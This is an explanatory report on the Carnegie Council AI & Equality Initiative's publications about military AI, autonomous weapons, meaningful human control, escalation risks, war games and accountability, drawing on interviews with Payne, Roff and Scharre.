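# The Carnegie Council's Artificial Intelligence & Equality Initiative on Military AI and Autonomous Weapons

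## What was the initiative, and what did it publish about war?

The Artificial Intelligence & Equality Initiative (AIEI) was a programme of the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, a nonprofit in New York. The Council, founded before the First World War, produces talks, podcasts and articles on ethics in foreign policy. The initiative's leaders were Wendell Wallach, an ethicist of technology, and Anja Kaspersen, a former UN disarmament official. Between 2021 and 2024, they and their guests published a small number of essays and interviews on AI in warfare.

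War was a side subject for the initiative. In February 2021 the Carnegie Council (2021) presented it as one of four "Impact Initiatives", alongside programmes on climate governance, migration and US foreign policy. Its stated purpose, which did not mention weapons, was to understand how AI affects equality, especially for vulnerable communities, and to propose ways to spread the benefits to everyone. In the same announcement, the Council said that another senior fellow, Arthur Holland Michel, was working on a separate initiative about AI ethics and international security. Much of the interest in military questions seems to have come from the two leaders, especially Kaspersen.

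### Kaspersen and Wallach

Kaspersen began as a Norwegian diplomat. According to the Carnegie Council's biographical page, *Anja Kaspersen*, she was senior director for geopolitics and international security at the World Economic Forum, then led strategic engagement and new technologies at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that acts as guardian of the law of war. A speaker's biography from Applied ML Days, a machine-learning conference, adds that her ICRC work included cyber security and AI. It dates her next post to 2017, when she became director of the Geneva branch of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs and deputy secretary-general of the Conference on Disarmament, a body of 65 states that negotiates arms treaties.

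That post brought her into the talks on autonomous weapons. According to a list of speeches kept by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, she delivered the remarks of its head, Izumi Nakamitsu, to the expert group on such weapons in April 2018. UN officials service these meetings and speak for the organisation, but states do the negotiating, so she knew the process well without having been a party to it. While at the Carnegie Council, she was also a director at the IEEE, a large engineers' association that writes technical standards. The IEEE later put its name to one of the initiative's governance proposals.

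Wallach came from machine ethics, the study of whether and how engineers can build machines that take moral considerations into account. He wrote *Moral Machines: Teaching Robots Right From Wrong* with the philosopher Colin Allen, and later published *A Dangerous Master*, about keeping emerging technologies under control. According to the Carnegie Council's *Wendell Wallach*, he had founded and run two computer consulting companies. He also chaired technology and ethics studies at Yale's bioethics centre for eleven years.

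Neither biography lists military service or work on weapons. The advisory board had some of that experience. Its 46 members included Mary "Missy" Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, and Dominik Stillhart of the ICRC.

### Autonomous weapons and the law that applies to them

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. UN documents use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. Such a weapon can be built from ordinary parts. Sensors such as radar or video cameras send data to software, which sorts what they detect into targets and everything else, and a gun, missile or bomb is then used to attack the targets.

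Peter Asaro, a campaigner for a ban, describes them in roughly the same way in the Carnegie Council's *Killer Robots, Ethics, & Governance, with Peter Asaro* (2020), but he restricts the term to systems that work "without human supervision". A gun turret that picks its own targets while an operator watches and can switch it off is autonomous on the first definition and arguably not on Asaro's. The difference matters to diplomats because a government can support a ban on unsupervised weapons and still keep the turret. Asaro granted that some older missile defences could also be called autonomous, but said that campaigners were not really trying to ban them because they shoot at missiles and not at people.

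Remotely piloted drones, such as the Predator and Reaper aircraft that the United States has used for targeted killing, are not autonomous weapons, because a distant crew watches a video feed and decides when to fire. They would be autonomous if software chose the targets.

AI that only recommends targets is a separate category because it is not a weapon. Israel's Gospel system, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza, extracts potential targets from intelligence data. Brianna Rosen of Oxford University, a former member of the White House National Security Council staff, discusses it in the Carnegie Council's *When the War Machine Decides* (2024). She cites a former head of the Israeli military, who said that output rose from 50 targets a year to 100 a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, and that the military acted on half of them. A person still approves each strike, and any aircraft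 or gun can carry it out. That person is said to be "in the loop", while someone who only supervises a system and can intervene is "on the loop". Rosen thinks the debate over autonomous weapons has drawn attention away from harm that military AI already does with people fully in the loop. Her objection is a reason to keep the categories separate, since a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover a system like Gospel.

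International humanitarian law, or the law of armed conflict, covers all of these technologies. Its main texts are the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and two Additional Protocols of 1977. Attackers must distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians. They may not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage, and they must take feasible precautions, such as verifying that a target is what they believe it to be. The rules don't mention autonomy, but they were written on the assumption that somebody plans and decides on an attack, so lawyers ask who that is when software picks the target.

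The law also requires states to conduct a weapons review before using a new weapon. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons, and the treaty does not oblige it to publish the result. The British campaign group Article 36, which introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate, is named after this provision.

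Governments have discussed new rules mainly within the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict or ban particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its member states have met on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and they decide by consensus. A text passes without a vote if no state objects, so a single government can block it. Defenders of the rule point out that any text adopted this way has at least the acquiescence of the major military powers. The UN General Assembly can adopt a resolution by majority, but its resolutions on such matters do not bind states.

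### The publications on war

The initiative produced eleven publications and one speech on war and on the international governance of AI. This report uses the Carnegie Council's dates for them.

- **November 9, 2021:** *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021), an essay by Kobi Leins and Kaspersen on why a human supervisor may be unable to control an AI system.
- **November 17, 2021:** Kaspersen's interview with Kenneth Payne of King's College London, author of *I, Warbot*, on AI and the character of war, a podcast from the Carnegie Council (2021).
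- **May 25, 2022:** Kaspersen's interview with Leins about her book on international law and new war technologies, chiefly nanomaterials.
- **February 7, 2023:** Wallach and Kaspersen's interview with Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology, who had earlier chaired the CCW expert group on autonomous weapons.
- **February 15–16, 2023:** Wallach's keynote at REAIM, the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, in The Hague.
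- **February 23, 2023:** the essay that grew out of the keynote, by Wallach (2023), *Is Humanity Risking Disaster?*
- **July 5, 2023:** "A Framework for the International Governance of AI", a proposal in five parts.
- **July 7, 2023:** "Achieving an International Framework for the Governance of AI", an article by Wallach and Kaspersen arguing for such a framework.
- **September 29, 2023:** "Envisioning Modalities for AI Governance", a submission to the UN technology envoy.
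- **October 4, 2023:** Kaspersen's article on governance "middleware", meaning arrangements that connect existing efforts to govern AI.
- **June 27, 2024:** Kaspersen's interview with Heather Roff of the Center for Naval Analyses, a US research organisation, on military ethics and the testing of AI systems.
- **July 24, 2024:** Kaspersen's interview with the defence analyst Paul Scharre, author of *Army of None*, on deterrence and arms control, published as the Carnegie Council's *AI & Warfare* (2024).

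REAIM was separate from the CCW. The Dutch government hosted it to move military AI up the international agenda, according to the government's *About REAIM 2023*, and invited companies, academics and campaigners as well as states.

The eleven publications make up about a ninth of the roughly one hundred items that the Carnegie Council files under the initiative's name, which include a few from 2016 to 2019. A stricter count would leave out the 2023 proposals, which concern AI in general; the Gill interview, which is about technology and multilateral diplomacy; and "Seven Myths," which opens with a nuclear false alarm but deals with AI systems of every kind. That leaves Wallach's essay and the interviews with Payne, Leins, Roff and Scharre, or about one item in twenty, and the Leins interview is more about materials than about AI. Most of the podcast's fifty or so episodes covered subjects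 unrelated to the military, such as algorithmic bias, AI in the Caribbean, brain-machine interfaces and trade unions. A few others touched on war in passing. In a 2022 episode that the Carnegie Council recommended to listeners that October, Wallach and Angela Kane, a former UN under-secretary-general, discussed AI and geopolitics, including the risk that AI could speed up armed conflict.

Because the initiative published so few items on war, the speakers' ties to it matter. Leins sat on its advisory board, wrote "Seven Myths" with Kaspersen and stood in as podcast host in June 2024, so her agreement with Kaspersen is not independent support. Payne, Roff, Scharre and Gill are a better test of the hosts' views because none of them sat on the board, and the first three came from the study of war and military ethics.

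### Whose views these are

Wallach's essay on autonomous weapons ends with a notice that its views are the author's and "do not necessarily reflect the position of Carnegie Council." The Council's description of its video channel, which stats.video reproduces, applies the same disclaimer to speakers. It would therefore be wrong to attribute the views in nearly everything on the list to the Council. For example, the judgment that meaningful human control of autonomous weapons appears impossible is Wallach's. Neither the Council nor Kaspersen has endorsed what guests say in interviews, and some guests plainly disagree with their hosts.

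Two of the 2023 governance documents are institutional statements, at least in form, and neither is primarily about weapons. The Carnegie Council describes the July 5 framework as its own proposal "in collaboration with IEEE", and the September 29 submission as a response from the initiative.

The Council has also published work on military AI that did not come from the initiative. The February 2020 interview with Asaro was an episode of *Global Ethics Weekly*, a podcast hosted by Alex Woodson, and is not in the Council's list of the initiative's output. Woodson mentioned in that episode that the podcast had already featured Roff, so there are two Roff interviews, and only the 2024 one is the initiative's. Holland Michel recorded the conversation with Rosen in March 2024, while the initiative was still running, but he made it with the Peace Research Institute Oslo as part of a project on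 drones. He was also on the initiative's advisory board, so the conversation is easy to mistake for the initiative's work. An interview with Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London about technology and conflict comes from another Council podcast, *Values & Interests*.

### When it began and ended

The Carnegie Council dates the initiative from 2019 to 2024, but the 2019 start is hard to reconcile with other records. The initiative held its first webinar, on the future of work, in autumn 2020, and the Council dates the first podcast episode to December 11, 2020. On December 21, Kaspersen was still calling the initiative "new" in the Carnegie Council's *AI & Equality Initiative* (2020). A Global Economic Summit biography lists Wallach as a fellow of the Council from 2020 to 2024. The Council does not explain the 2019 date, which may refer to preparatory work.

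The Council has given the year it closed the initiative, but no exact date or reason. It now writes about the initiative in the past tense and lists Kaspersen, Wallach and every member of the advisory board as "former". In January 2026, the newest episode on the Council's page for the podcast was a conversation with the AI researcher Sara Hooker about large models, dated July 31, 2024. It came out a week after the Scharre interview, the initiative's last publication on war. The Council says that it continues to work on emerging technology and international affairs.

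## Can people keep meaningful control of AI weapons?

Wallach, Leins and Kaspersen doubted that people can keep meaningful control of weapons that use AI. Heather Roff, who helped to define meaningful human control, told Kaspersen in 2024 that many people misread the term. The four disagree partly about what people and machines can do, and partly about what the term means.

### How the phrase reached the UN

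The phrase "meaningful human control" goes back to Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British policy. A minister had just promised Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". Yet the Ministry of Defence had written in 2011 that letting a drone fire based on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step" and could be lawful. The two positions were compatible only if "human control" meant very little, such as setting the limits of a mission in advance.

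Article 36 therefore asked for meaningful control "over individual attacks", with three requirements. The operator and planners need adequate information about the target area, why each target was suggested and the likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome. One attack may include several targets, but Article 36 considers control no longer meaningful if a weapon carries out several attacks that each need fresh thought.

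Wallach says the phrase was introduced at the UN in Geneva in 2015, which is probably too late. The CCW talks began in May 2014, and that month Article 36 issued a paper arguing that someone who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on is not in meaningful control. Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, cites that paper in his own study of the subject, *The End of the Loop* (2026).

As the phrase spread, people dropped the words "over individual attacks". UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warned in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* that this left unclear whether humans were meant to control the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, say they think the vagueness helped governments with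 different positions talk to each other. By 2016, according to Wallach, everyone was using the phrase and meaning different things by it. Britain later chose its own wording, "context-appropriate human involvement". Campaigners quoted in UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons* welcomed this wording but found it short on detail. The CCW has still not turned any of these formulas into law. Its review conference in November 2026 ended without a decision to negotiate a treaty, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

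### Seven objections to a human on the loop

In their 2021 essay for the Carnegie Council, Leins and Kaspersen mainly attack the idea that a person watching an AI system can step in when something goes wrong. They believe policymakers adopted the term "on the loop" to move people further away from the systems.

Two of their seven objections concern what one person can understand. The "loop" is the whole system, including sensors, old and often poor data, machine learning and the parts that act on the world, and nobody can oversee all of that at once. A supervisor also can't inspect the code while it runs, because few people have the skill and fewer still have the security clearance.

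Leins and Kaspersen argue that supervisors also get bored, stop paying attention to a system that mostly runs itself, and tend to assume that it cannot fail. When it does fail, it may act too fast for anyone to challenge it. Supervising from a distance makes this worse, because networks add delay and sensors miss things that a person on the spot would notice.

The remaining objections concern more than the moment when a weapon is used. Only a narrow group of people understand these systems. They may not represent the people the systems affect, and they may lose out to commercial interests. As automation spreads, fewer people will have the skills to question a whole system.

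The essay is short and names no studies, even for its claim about boredom, but other writers offer some support. Amoroso and Tamburrini report that "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine too much, gets worse when a person's only role is to override decisions the machine has already made. DiNapoli describes the US Army's C-RAM, a gun that fires hundreds of rounds at incoming rockets and mortar shells. An operator authorises it to fire, but a former operator said this approaches the limits of human reaction time.

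Leins and Kaspersen contrast such systems with the case of Stanislav Petrov. In 1983, Petrov's job in the Soviet air defence forces was to alert the leadership if the data supported a nuclear launch. When the warning system signalled an attack, he correctly judged that it had malfunctioned, because he understood the limits of machine analysis. They write that Petrov had 30 minutes to decide, whereas today's automated systems decide in milliseconds.

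That comparison confuses the time a person had with the time a computer needs. Software that finds a target in milliseconds can still wait half an hour for approval, unless the target is something like an incoming missile. Petrov's story is evidence that human control can work when a person has time, technical knowledge and the authority to doubt the machine. Leins and Kaspersen ask whether anyone in his position today would have that authority, which is a better question than the one about speed.

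Leins and Kaspersen's alternative is to ask first whether automation suits the problem at all, and whether it is lawful and ethical. If so, experts from different fields should take part throughout the system's development and life. They expect this to achieve far more than any human on the loop. But this is also a kind of human control, exercised earlier.

### Wallach's case that control "appears impossible"

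Wallach's objection covers the whole life of a weapon, so moving control to an earlier stage does not fully answer it. At REAIM he heard generals promise that humans would keep meaningful control, because only responsible, accountable commanders would deploy autonomous weapons. He calls such arguments naive. In his keynote he said that meaningful control "appears impossible". In the essay he is slightly more careful, writing that control throughout a munition's life would need vast and costly infrastructure and looks "difficult if not impossible to implement".

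One reason is that systems which learn can change. New inputs may alter how a weapon behaves, so a test result can soon go out of date and militaries would have to test almost constantly. Another is that AI systems work by probability. In a setting as complex as war they will sometimes do things nobody expected, and a weapon with a large payload can turn one such error into a disaster. (Wallach also thinks that deterrence pushes the United States and China to hand over more decisions.)

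The point about learning is weaker for software that a military freezes after testing it. A frozen system can still meet conditions that the testers never tried, but it does not change on its own. Expensive tests are also still possible, and a government that cannot afford adequate ones could decide not to field the weapon.

Wallach illustrates rare failures with the example of a commander who has to act quickly to save lives and sends an autonomous drone with a powerful munition. The commander knows that the mission has an 87% chance of success and a 13% chance of failure, but not that there is also a 1% chance that the drone will escalate hostilities. Wallach defines risk as probability multiplied by impact. Suppose that a failed mission leads to ten deaths and an escalation leads to 10,000. The expected number of deaths is then 1.3 from failure and 100 from escalation, so the commander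 has considered only the smaller risk.

Repeated use raises the chance of escalation. If each use carries a 1% chance, the chance of at least one escalation in 100 independent uses is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. This calculation and the death tolls above are this report's, not Wallach's. Real missions would not be fully independent, because drones that share software also share its flaws. At the same average risk, this would make both no escalations and several escalations more likely over 100 uses.

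The example is a good answer to the generals. A conscientious commander who lacks essential information is not in control, and would fail Article 36's 2013 test for that reason. But the example does not show that nobody could have known about the 1%. An organisation that runs thousands of trials might notice a fault that appears once in a hundred missions, even if a single officer would be unlikely to. Even then, escalation depends partly on how an enemy reacts, which no test range can reproduce.

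### Roff's account of the concept

Roff places much of human control in organisations. She began working with Richard Moyes of Article 36 in 2014. Moyes had coined the phrase, she told the Carnegie Council, but had not put much "conceptual meat" behind it. Their account covers three periods:

- **Before a war:** militaries test and evaluate systems, and verify that they work as intended.
- **During a war:** they maintain the systems, control targeting and set limits on appropriate use.
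- **After harm occurs:** they have procedures for holding individual people accountable, since nobody can hold a tool accountable.

Roff said that the concept never required a human in the loop. She dislikes the idea of the loop because it draws attention to where the person is rather than what the person needs. She thinks designers should ask how long an operator can stay attentive, how many alerts are useful and how the screen should present them. She would also replace the term "trust" in AI with "confidence", meaning a statistical estimate of how often a system fails under given conditions.

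Roff adds in *Magnifying human confusion* (Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, spring 2024) that meaningful control never meant physical control, since nobody controls an arrow after releasing it. A rule that somebody must always pull the trigger could even lead a military to choose an unguided mortar over a more accurate system that would do less harm.

She also thinks that the concept and the US standard of "appropriate human judgment" are "essentially saying the same thing", except that the American version is more tactical. It concerns whether the engineers did their work properly and whether the operator used the system correctly at the time. DiNapoli similarly believes that the Defense Department already applies meaningful human control, but in a disjointed form. He wants it to drop the concept of the loop and adopt meaningful human control as its standard for targeting.

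He gives a good example of what the idea of a "human in the loop" leaves out. In 2017 the US destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew, but federal accident investigators later found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely.

Roff's recent statements make meaningful human control look looser than it was in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), a paper for CCW delegates. Roff and Moyes also describe control before, during and after a conflict, and do not require a person to approve every shot. But they insist that a weapon may not go from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to, and that each attack needs human legal judgment. Orders from a distant headquarters are not enough, because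 the law addresses the people who plan or decide on a particular attack.

Much therefore depends on what counts as one attack. Roff and Moyes admit that the law does not settle how far apart the targets may be or how long an attack may last. They warn that autonomy could stretch the term "attack" so far that a commander has no real idea what will happen. In her 2024 article, Roff imagines an aircraft that flies to a location, assesses threats, chooses a munition, fires and returns home. She says this could be consistent with meaningful human control. Under Roff and Moyes's 2016 account, that is true only if the whole flight is a single attack that someone has properly judged.

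### Matching control to the task

In the Carnegie Council's *AI & Warfare* (2024), Scharre separates factual questions from decisions that require judgment. He imagines a person holding an object. With good training data, AI could probably tell whether it is a rifle or a rake better than people can. But whether the person is a lawful target depends on context, such as what they have been doing. Reasonable people may disagree about that, and Scharre expects that humans will have to make such judgments for some time.

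Even the factual question is harder when someone is trying to deceive the machine. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite tests from several years ago in which image-recognition software wrongly identified a turtle as a rifle.

They would vary the amount of human control according to what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. In every case, people must be able to prevent a malfunction from causing unlawful harm, remain responsible under criminal law and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about life and death. Their model has five levels of control, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

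| Level | Who does what | Where Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | Everywhere |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Targets that people chose during planning; human targets in places without civilians, such as the high seas |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks, and a supervisor can stop it | Purely defensive systems that attack objects such as incoming shells |
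| 5 | Software selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Nowhere, unless limits of time and place are so tight that a person has in effect chosen the target |

Israel's Harpy NG shows why the setting matters. It can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radar to attack. During that time the enemy could move a mobile radar next to a school, so the judgment somebody made at launch may no longer hold. Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, raises fewer problems.

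Levels 1 and 2 would be compulsory unless states had agreed on an exception. This is a cautious rule, but it needs a treaty, which is hard to get because the CCW decides by consensus.

### What the objections refute

Leins and Kaspersen make a convincing case against relying on last-second supervision. Their points about boredom, speed and distance concern a person who watches a system while it runs, so they do not apply to an earlier decision to let a weapon operate for ten minutes over empty sea and fire only at missiles. The objection that no one person understands the whole system is also much weaker if several people share the work and can together predict what the system will do.

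Wallach's doubts about testing are a more serious problem for Roff, who provides some of the best evidence for them. She told Kaspersen that the US military has too few people and test ranges to evaluate autonomous systems properly. Engineers struggle to write requirements for a system's behaviour, and a system trained in California may not recognise what it sees in a jungle. If control depends on what happens before a war, these problems weaken that control, and the loss of skills that worries Leins and Kaspersen would weaken it further.

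Neither essay shows that human control is impossible for every AI weapon. People can plausibly control a weapon with a narrow task in a setting they understand. But until somebody shows that the testing works, Wallach's pessimism seems justified for a weapon that keeps learning or that searches a wide, crowded area for hours.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent writing on military AI supports the objections to supervision, though not always the pessimism. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that putting a person in front of a machine creates "a false sense of security". Cognitive offloading, or handing mental work to a machine, frees people for harder decisions, but they may hand over their judgment too and follow the machine despite contrary evidence.

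Kahn, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, draws on an example from the US Navy rather than a new experiment. The Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because correcting the computer makes a crash more likely. The pilot remains responsible without being in direct control. Kahn expects militaries to manage such risks better than companies do, through testing, doctrine and training. But the example suits her case because a catapult launch, unlike many targeting decisions, is a repeated manoeuvre with a known right answer.

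The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, is a harder test. It concerns AI that helps people find and choose targets, not autonomous weapons. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), the Maven system, made by the US company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. That average does not prove that proper review was impossible, because it does not account for how many people were working in parallel or when they did the work. Fifty teams working around the clock could have spent 72 minutes on each target, and planners may have studied some targets for months before the war. Staff could also have spent hours on a few targets and only seconds on each of hundreds of others. To judge the quality of control, investigators would need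 to know how long reviewers spent on each target and what information they had.

One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek described press reports that cited US officials and blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision, but did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. By November 26 the Pentagon had not released its findings.

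These explanations describe different failures, and more than one may be true. If the intelligence was outdated, a careful reviewer could have approved the strike in good faith. If people ignored warnings, the organisation had the information it needed but failed to act on it. If people relied too heavily on AI, that would be the automation bias Kahn describes. A human could have made the final decision in all three cases, so Amodei's assurance does not show whether anyone had meaningful control.

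## How did the initiative and its guests expect AI to change war?

Wallach expected AI to make war faster and harder to stop. Payne thought it would change who makes tactical decisions, but he expected people to keep making the strategic ones for the rest of his lifetime. Roff saw less change, saying that armies still divide up territory and airspace and defend their share much as they did in the Second World War.

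### Speed and deterrence

Wallach sees autonomous weapons as a continuation of Cold War deterrence, which led each side to adopt ever more advanced weapons. His example is the Trident submarine, which could travel under the Arctic ice and so cut the time between a launch and the destruction of Moscow. Soviet leaders would have had too little time to work out whether an attack was real, which made them more likely to automate retaliation or strike first. At REAIM, generals similarly defended autonomous weapons by arguing that combat was becoming too fast for trained people. Wallach expects growing reliance on AI to weaken human control until nobody takes responsibility.

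*Algorithmic Stability*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the Soviet Union's "dead hand" as a fast, automated system for launching nuclear weapons.

In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), Burgess Laird explains how speed could start or widen a war. A government that fears a sudden, crippling attack may decide to strike first. Once fighting begins, it may move faster than leaders can exchange messages. A weapon programmed to exploit every opening may treat an enemy's pause, meant as a sign of restraint, as a chance to attack. Laird also imagines NATO drones attacking air defences in Kaliningrad to help expel a Russian invasion force from the Baltics. Russia's nuclear forces rely on some of the same networks as those defences, so Moscow might think NATO was trying to destroy its nuclear weapons and use them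 while it still could.

None of this makes automation inevitable, because a government can wait if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a first strike. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, AI's effect fundamentally depends on this ability to strike back. Payne thought that nobody could disarm the United States. He worried more about Britain, which keeps all its nuclear missiles on submarines, because AI is good at finding faint patterns in noisy data and might help locate them. Wallach's argument is therefore stronger for countries with small or vulnerable arsenals than for the United States, one of the two rivals he is most concerned about.

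### The RAND war game

Payne told the Carnegie Council in 2021 about a war game that seemed to show this pressure at work. As he remembered it, people played the United States and its allies against China, and imagined both sides had AI systems helping to make strategic decisions. Neither side knew how much the other had handed over to machines. Players assumed the enemy's system was more autonomous, so they hurried to escalate first. Payne did not know whether a real crisis would go the same way.

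The game comes from RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues, including Laird. China was the dominant power in the region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it. Junichi Fukuda described the moves in an article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in December 2020:

1. The United States launched a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI adviser. This had little effect because the carrier was not very modern.
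2. Japan and the United States held exercises around the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences on full automatic. China only watched.
3. On its AI's instructions, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point, and the blockade failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine operations, which sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. It then shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines.
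5. Japan and the United States sank a Chinese submarine with its crew on board. These were the first deaths.
6. China fired missiles at the allied fleets and caused casualties. The fleets withdrew and China declared victory, but the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

Fukuda's account does not support Payne's memory of why the game escalated. China did nothing when its rivals put their missile defences on automatic. Fukuda blames the escalation on the Americans' confusion over the blockade and on how small a step it felt to attack a machine. RAND found that the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation, and that players changed their systems' autonomy settings to show resolve. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong said that the first deaths "really raised the temperature".

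According to Fukuda, RAND considered escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting. Japan and the United States roughly followed this pattern. China instead left many decisions to AI while keeping people in harm's way. But the allies' caution let China decide when to escalate, which suggests that keeping people in charge could put a military at a disadvantage.

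RAND called the study "exploratory" and recommended more games. As far as Payne knew, no computers took part, so the game is evidence of how people behave when they imagine fighting alongside and against machines, not of how the machines would behave.

CSIS came closer to testing Payne's point in two games in early 2023. The 29 players, who all had at least ten years' experience in national security, advised a fictional country whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear-armed rival. The researchers randomly split them into two groups and told only one group the extent of the rival's AI, but otherwise gave both the same briefing. The rival followed a script and became more violent in each of three rounds.

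The two groups responded with about the same force in the first round and gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk in later rounds. But after heavy conventional attacks in the third round, the players who did not know about the rival's AI hit back harder. This fits the idea that uncertainty is dangerous, though only once a war has begun.

The evidence is thin. CSIS reported six comparisons between the groups and found a statistically significant difference in one. If the tests were independent and used the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce at least one such result about 26% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶). The researchers wanted a wider range of players, including more from outside the United States, and more than two versions of the briefing.

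### Is there an arms race?

Payne believed that the United States and China were already in an arms race over AI. He attributed it to the "security dilemma," in which one country fears what its rival may be acquiring and invests in the same technology, and the rival sees this and invests more. The problem is worse with AI because nobody knows how much it will add to fighting power or who will use it best. Payne knew that Scharre disagreed. Scharre compared AI to electricity, a technology with many uses, rather than to a weapon such as a missile. Payne accepted the comparison but thought the military uses were important enough to cause a race anyway.

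In July 2024 Scharre told the Carnegie Council that, by the best independent estimates, AI took up about 1% of US military spending. He concluded that there was no arms race and that, in practice, the Pentagon did not treat AI as a priority. He agreed that countries and companies were competing intensely over the technology. But military budgets mostly repeat the previous year's, ships and aircraft take decades to build, and he thought it was still unclear what AI's decisive military use would be.

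An AI share of one per cent of the Pentagon's budget would be about $8.75 billion a year, based on Roff's total of $875 billion. That is a lot of money, but by Scharre's account the Navy had spent more on three destroyers, so his point about priorities was fair.

The figure is a poor test of Payne's claim, though, because private companies pay for much of AI's development and software can change what a weapon does for far less than the price of a ship. A better test is whether rivals react to each other, and Laird gives some evidence that they do. In 2020, he wrote, the Pentagon saw AI as one way to offset Chinese and Russian defences, while China's military feared falling a generation behind the Americans. That is close to what Payne described, even if the spending was still modest. The 1% estimate also predates the military's heavy use of AI in the 2026 Iran war, so it doesn't reflect current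 spending.

### Giving orders to a machine

Armies often tell officers what to achieve and let them decide how, a practice known as mission command. Payne compared the use of autonomous weapons to this, but said it is much harder for a commander to imagine how a machine will react to a surprise, or to learn whether to trust it, than it is with a human subordinate. Complex systems also fail in ways that nobody planned for, as at Chernobyl, and an enemy will try to cause such failures.

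Commanders may also change their minds after sending a machine into battle, and Payne asked how they would get new orders to it. Laird points out that jamming can cut the link to a remotely piloted drone, whereas an autonomous one can carry on alone. So autonomy is most attractive in the conditions where new orders are hardest to send, since jamming may also stop anyone from calling the autonomous drone back.

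The fighting in Ukraine had already made this a practical matter. Scharre, who had recently been there, said that jamming was driving work on autonomy. This pressure differs from the one Wallach describes, because a drone that has lost its radio link may have to finish an attack alone even if its operator had plenty of time to think.

Scharre was more hopeful about machines' ability to understand what an order is for. Soldiers ordered to seize a hill will realise they should go to the next hill if the enemy is there instead. Older, rule-based software could not do this, but by 2024 large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, were beginning to, though with many failings. That might help a machine follow a badly worded order, but it would not make up for a new order that never arrived.

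### Who answers for mistakes?

In today's armed forces, commanders are responsible for giving lawful orders and subordinates must refuse unlawful ones. Payne doubted that this arrangement would work for a commander who takes an autonomous weapon out of its box, follows the instructions and sees it do something unexpected. He suspected that responsibility would lie more with companies and governments. Wallach also expected commanders to escape blame, because they could excuse themselves by citing national security and the high chance of success they had anticipated.

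Payne's solution could leave a gap, because companies can pay compensation but may know little about how a military uses their products, as with Anthropic and the Minab strike. A commander can be responsible for using an algorithm carelessly without understanding how it works. Sending a weapon into conditions that its testers never covered is a human decision that a court could judge, but only if the testers recorded the weapon's limits and told the commander about them.

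### Testing, repairs and suppliers

The shortage of testers that Roff described is therefore a problem for accountability as well as safety. She was just as worried about repairs, which she called the boring part of robots in war. The Pentagon's Replicator programme aimed to build hundreds or thousands of cheap, expendable autonomous systems. Officials talked about producing them and training people to operate them, but Roff heard much less about who would fix them.

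Rust, salt and sand damage sensors, and a unit far from its base may have no spare parts and poor communications. Sending equipment away for repair creates a supply line that the unit has to protect. After a repair, someone else needs to check that the machine still behaves as it should, especially if it is now working among plants and terrain that were not in its training data. Roff did not see how the military would find people to do this in front-line squads when it could not find enough for its own test centres. Disposable drones need fewer repairs but still have to be tested.

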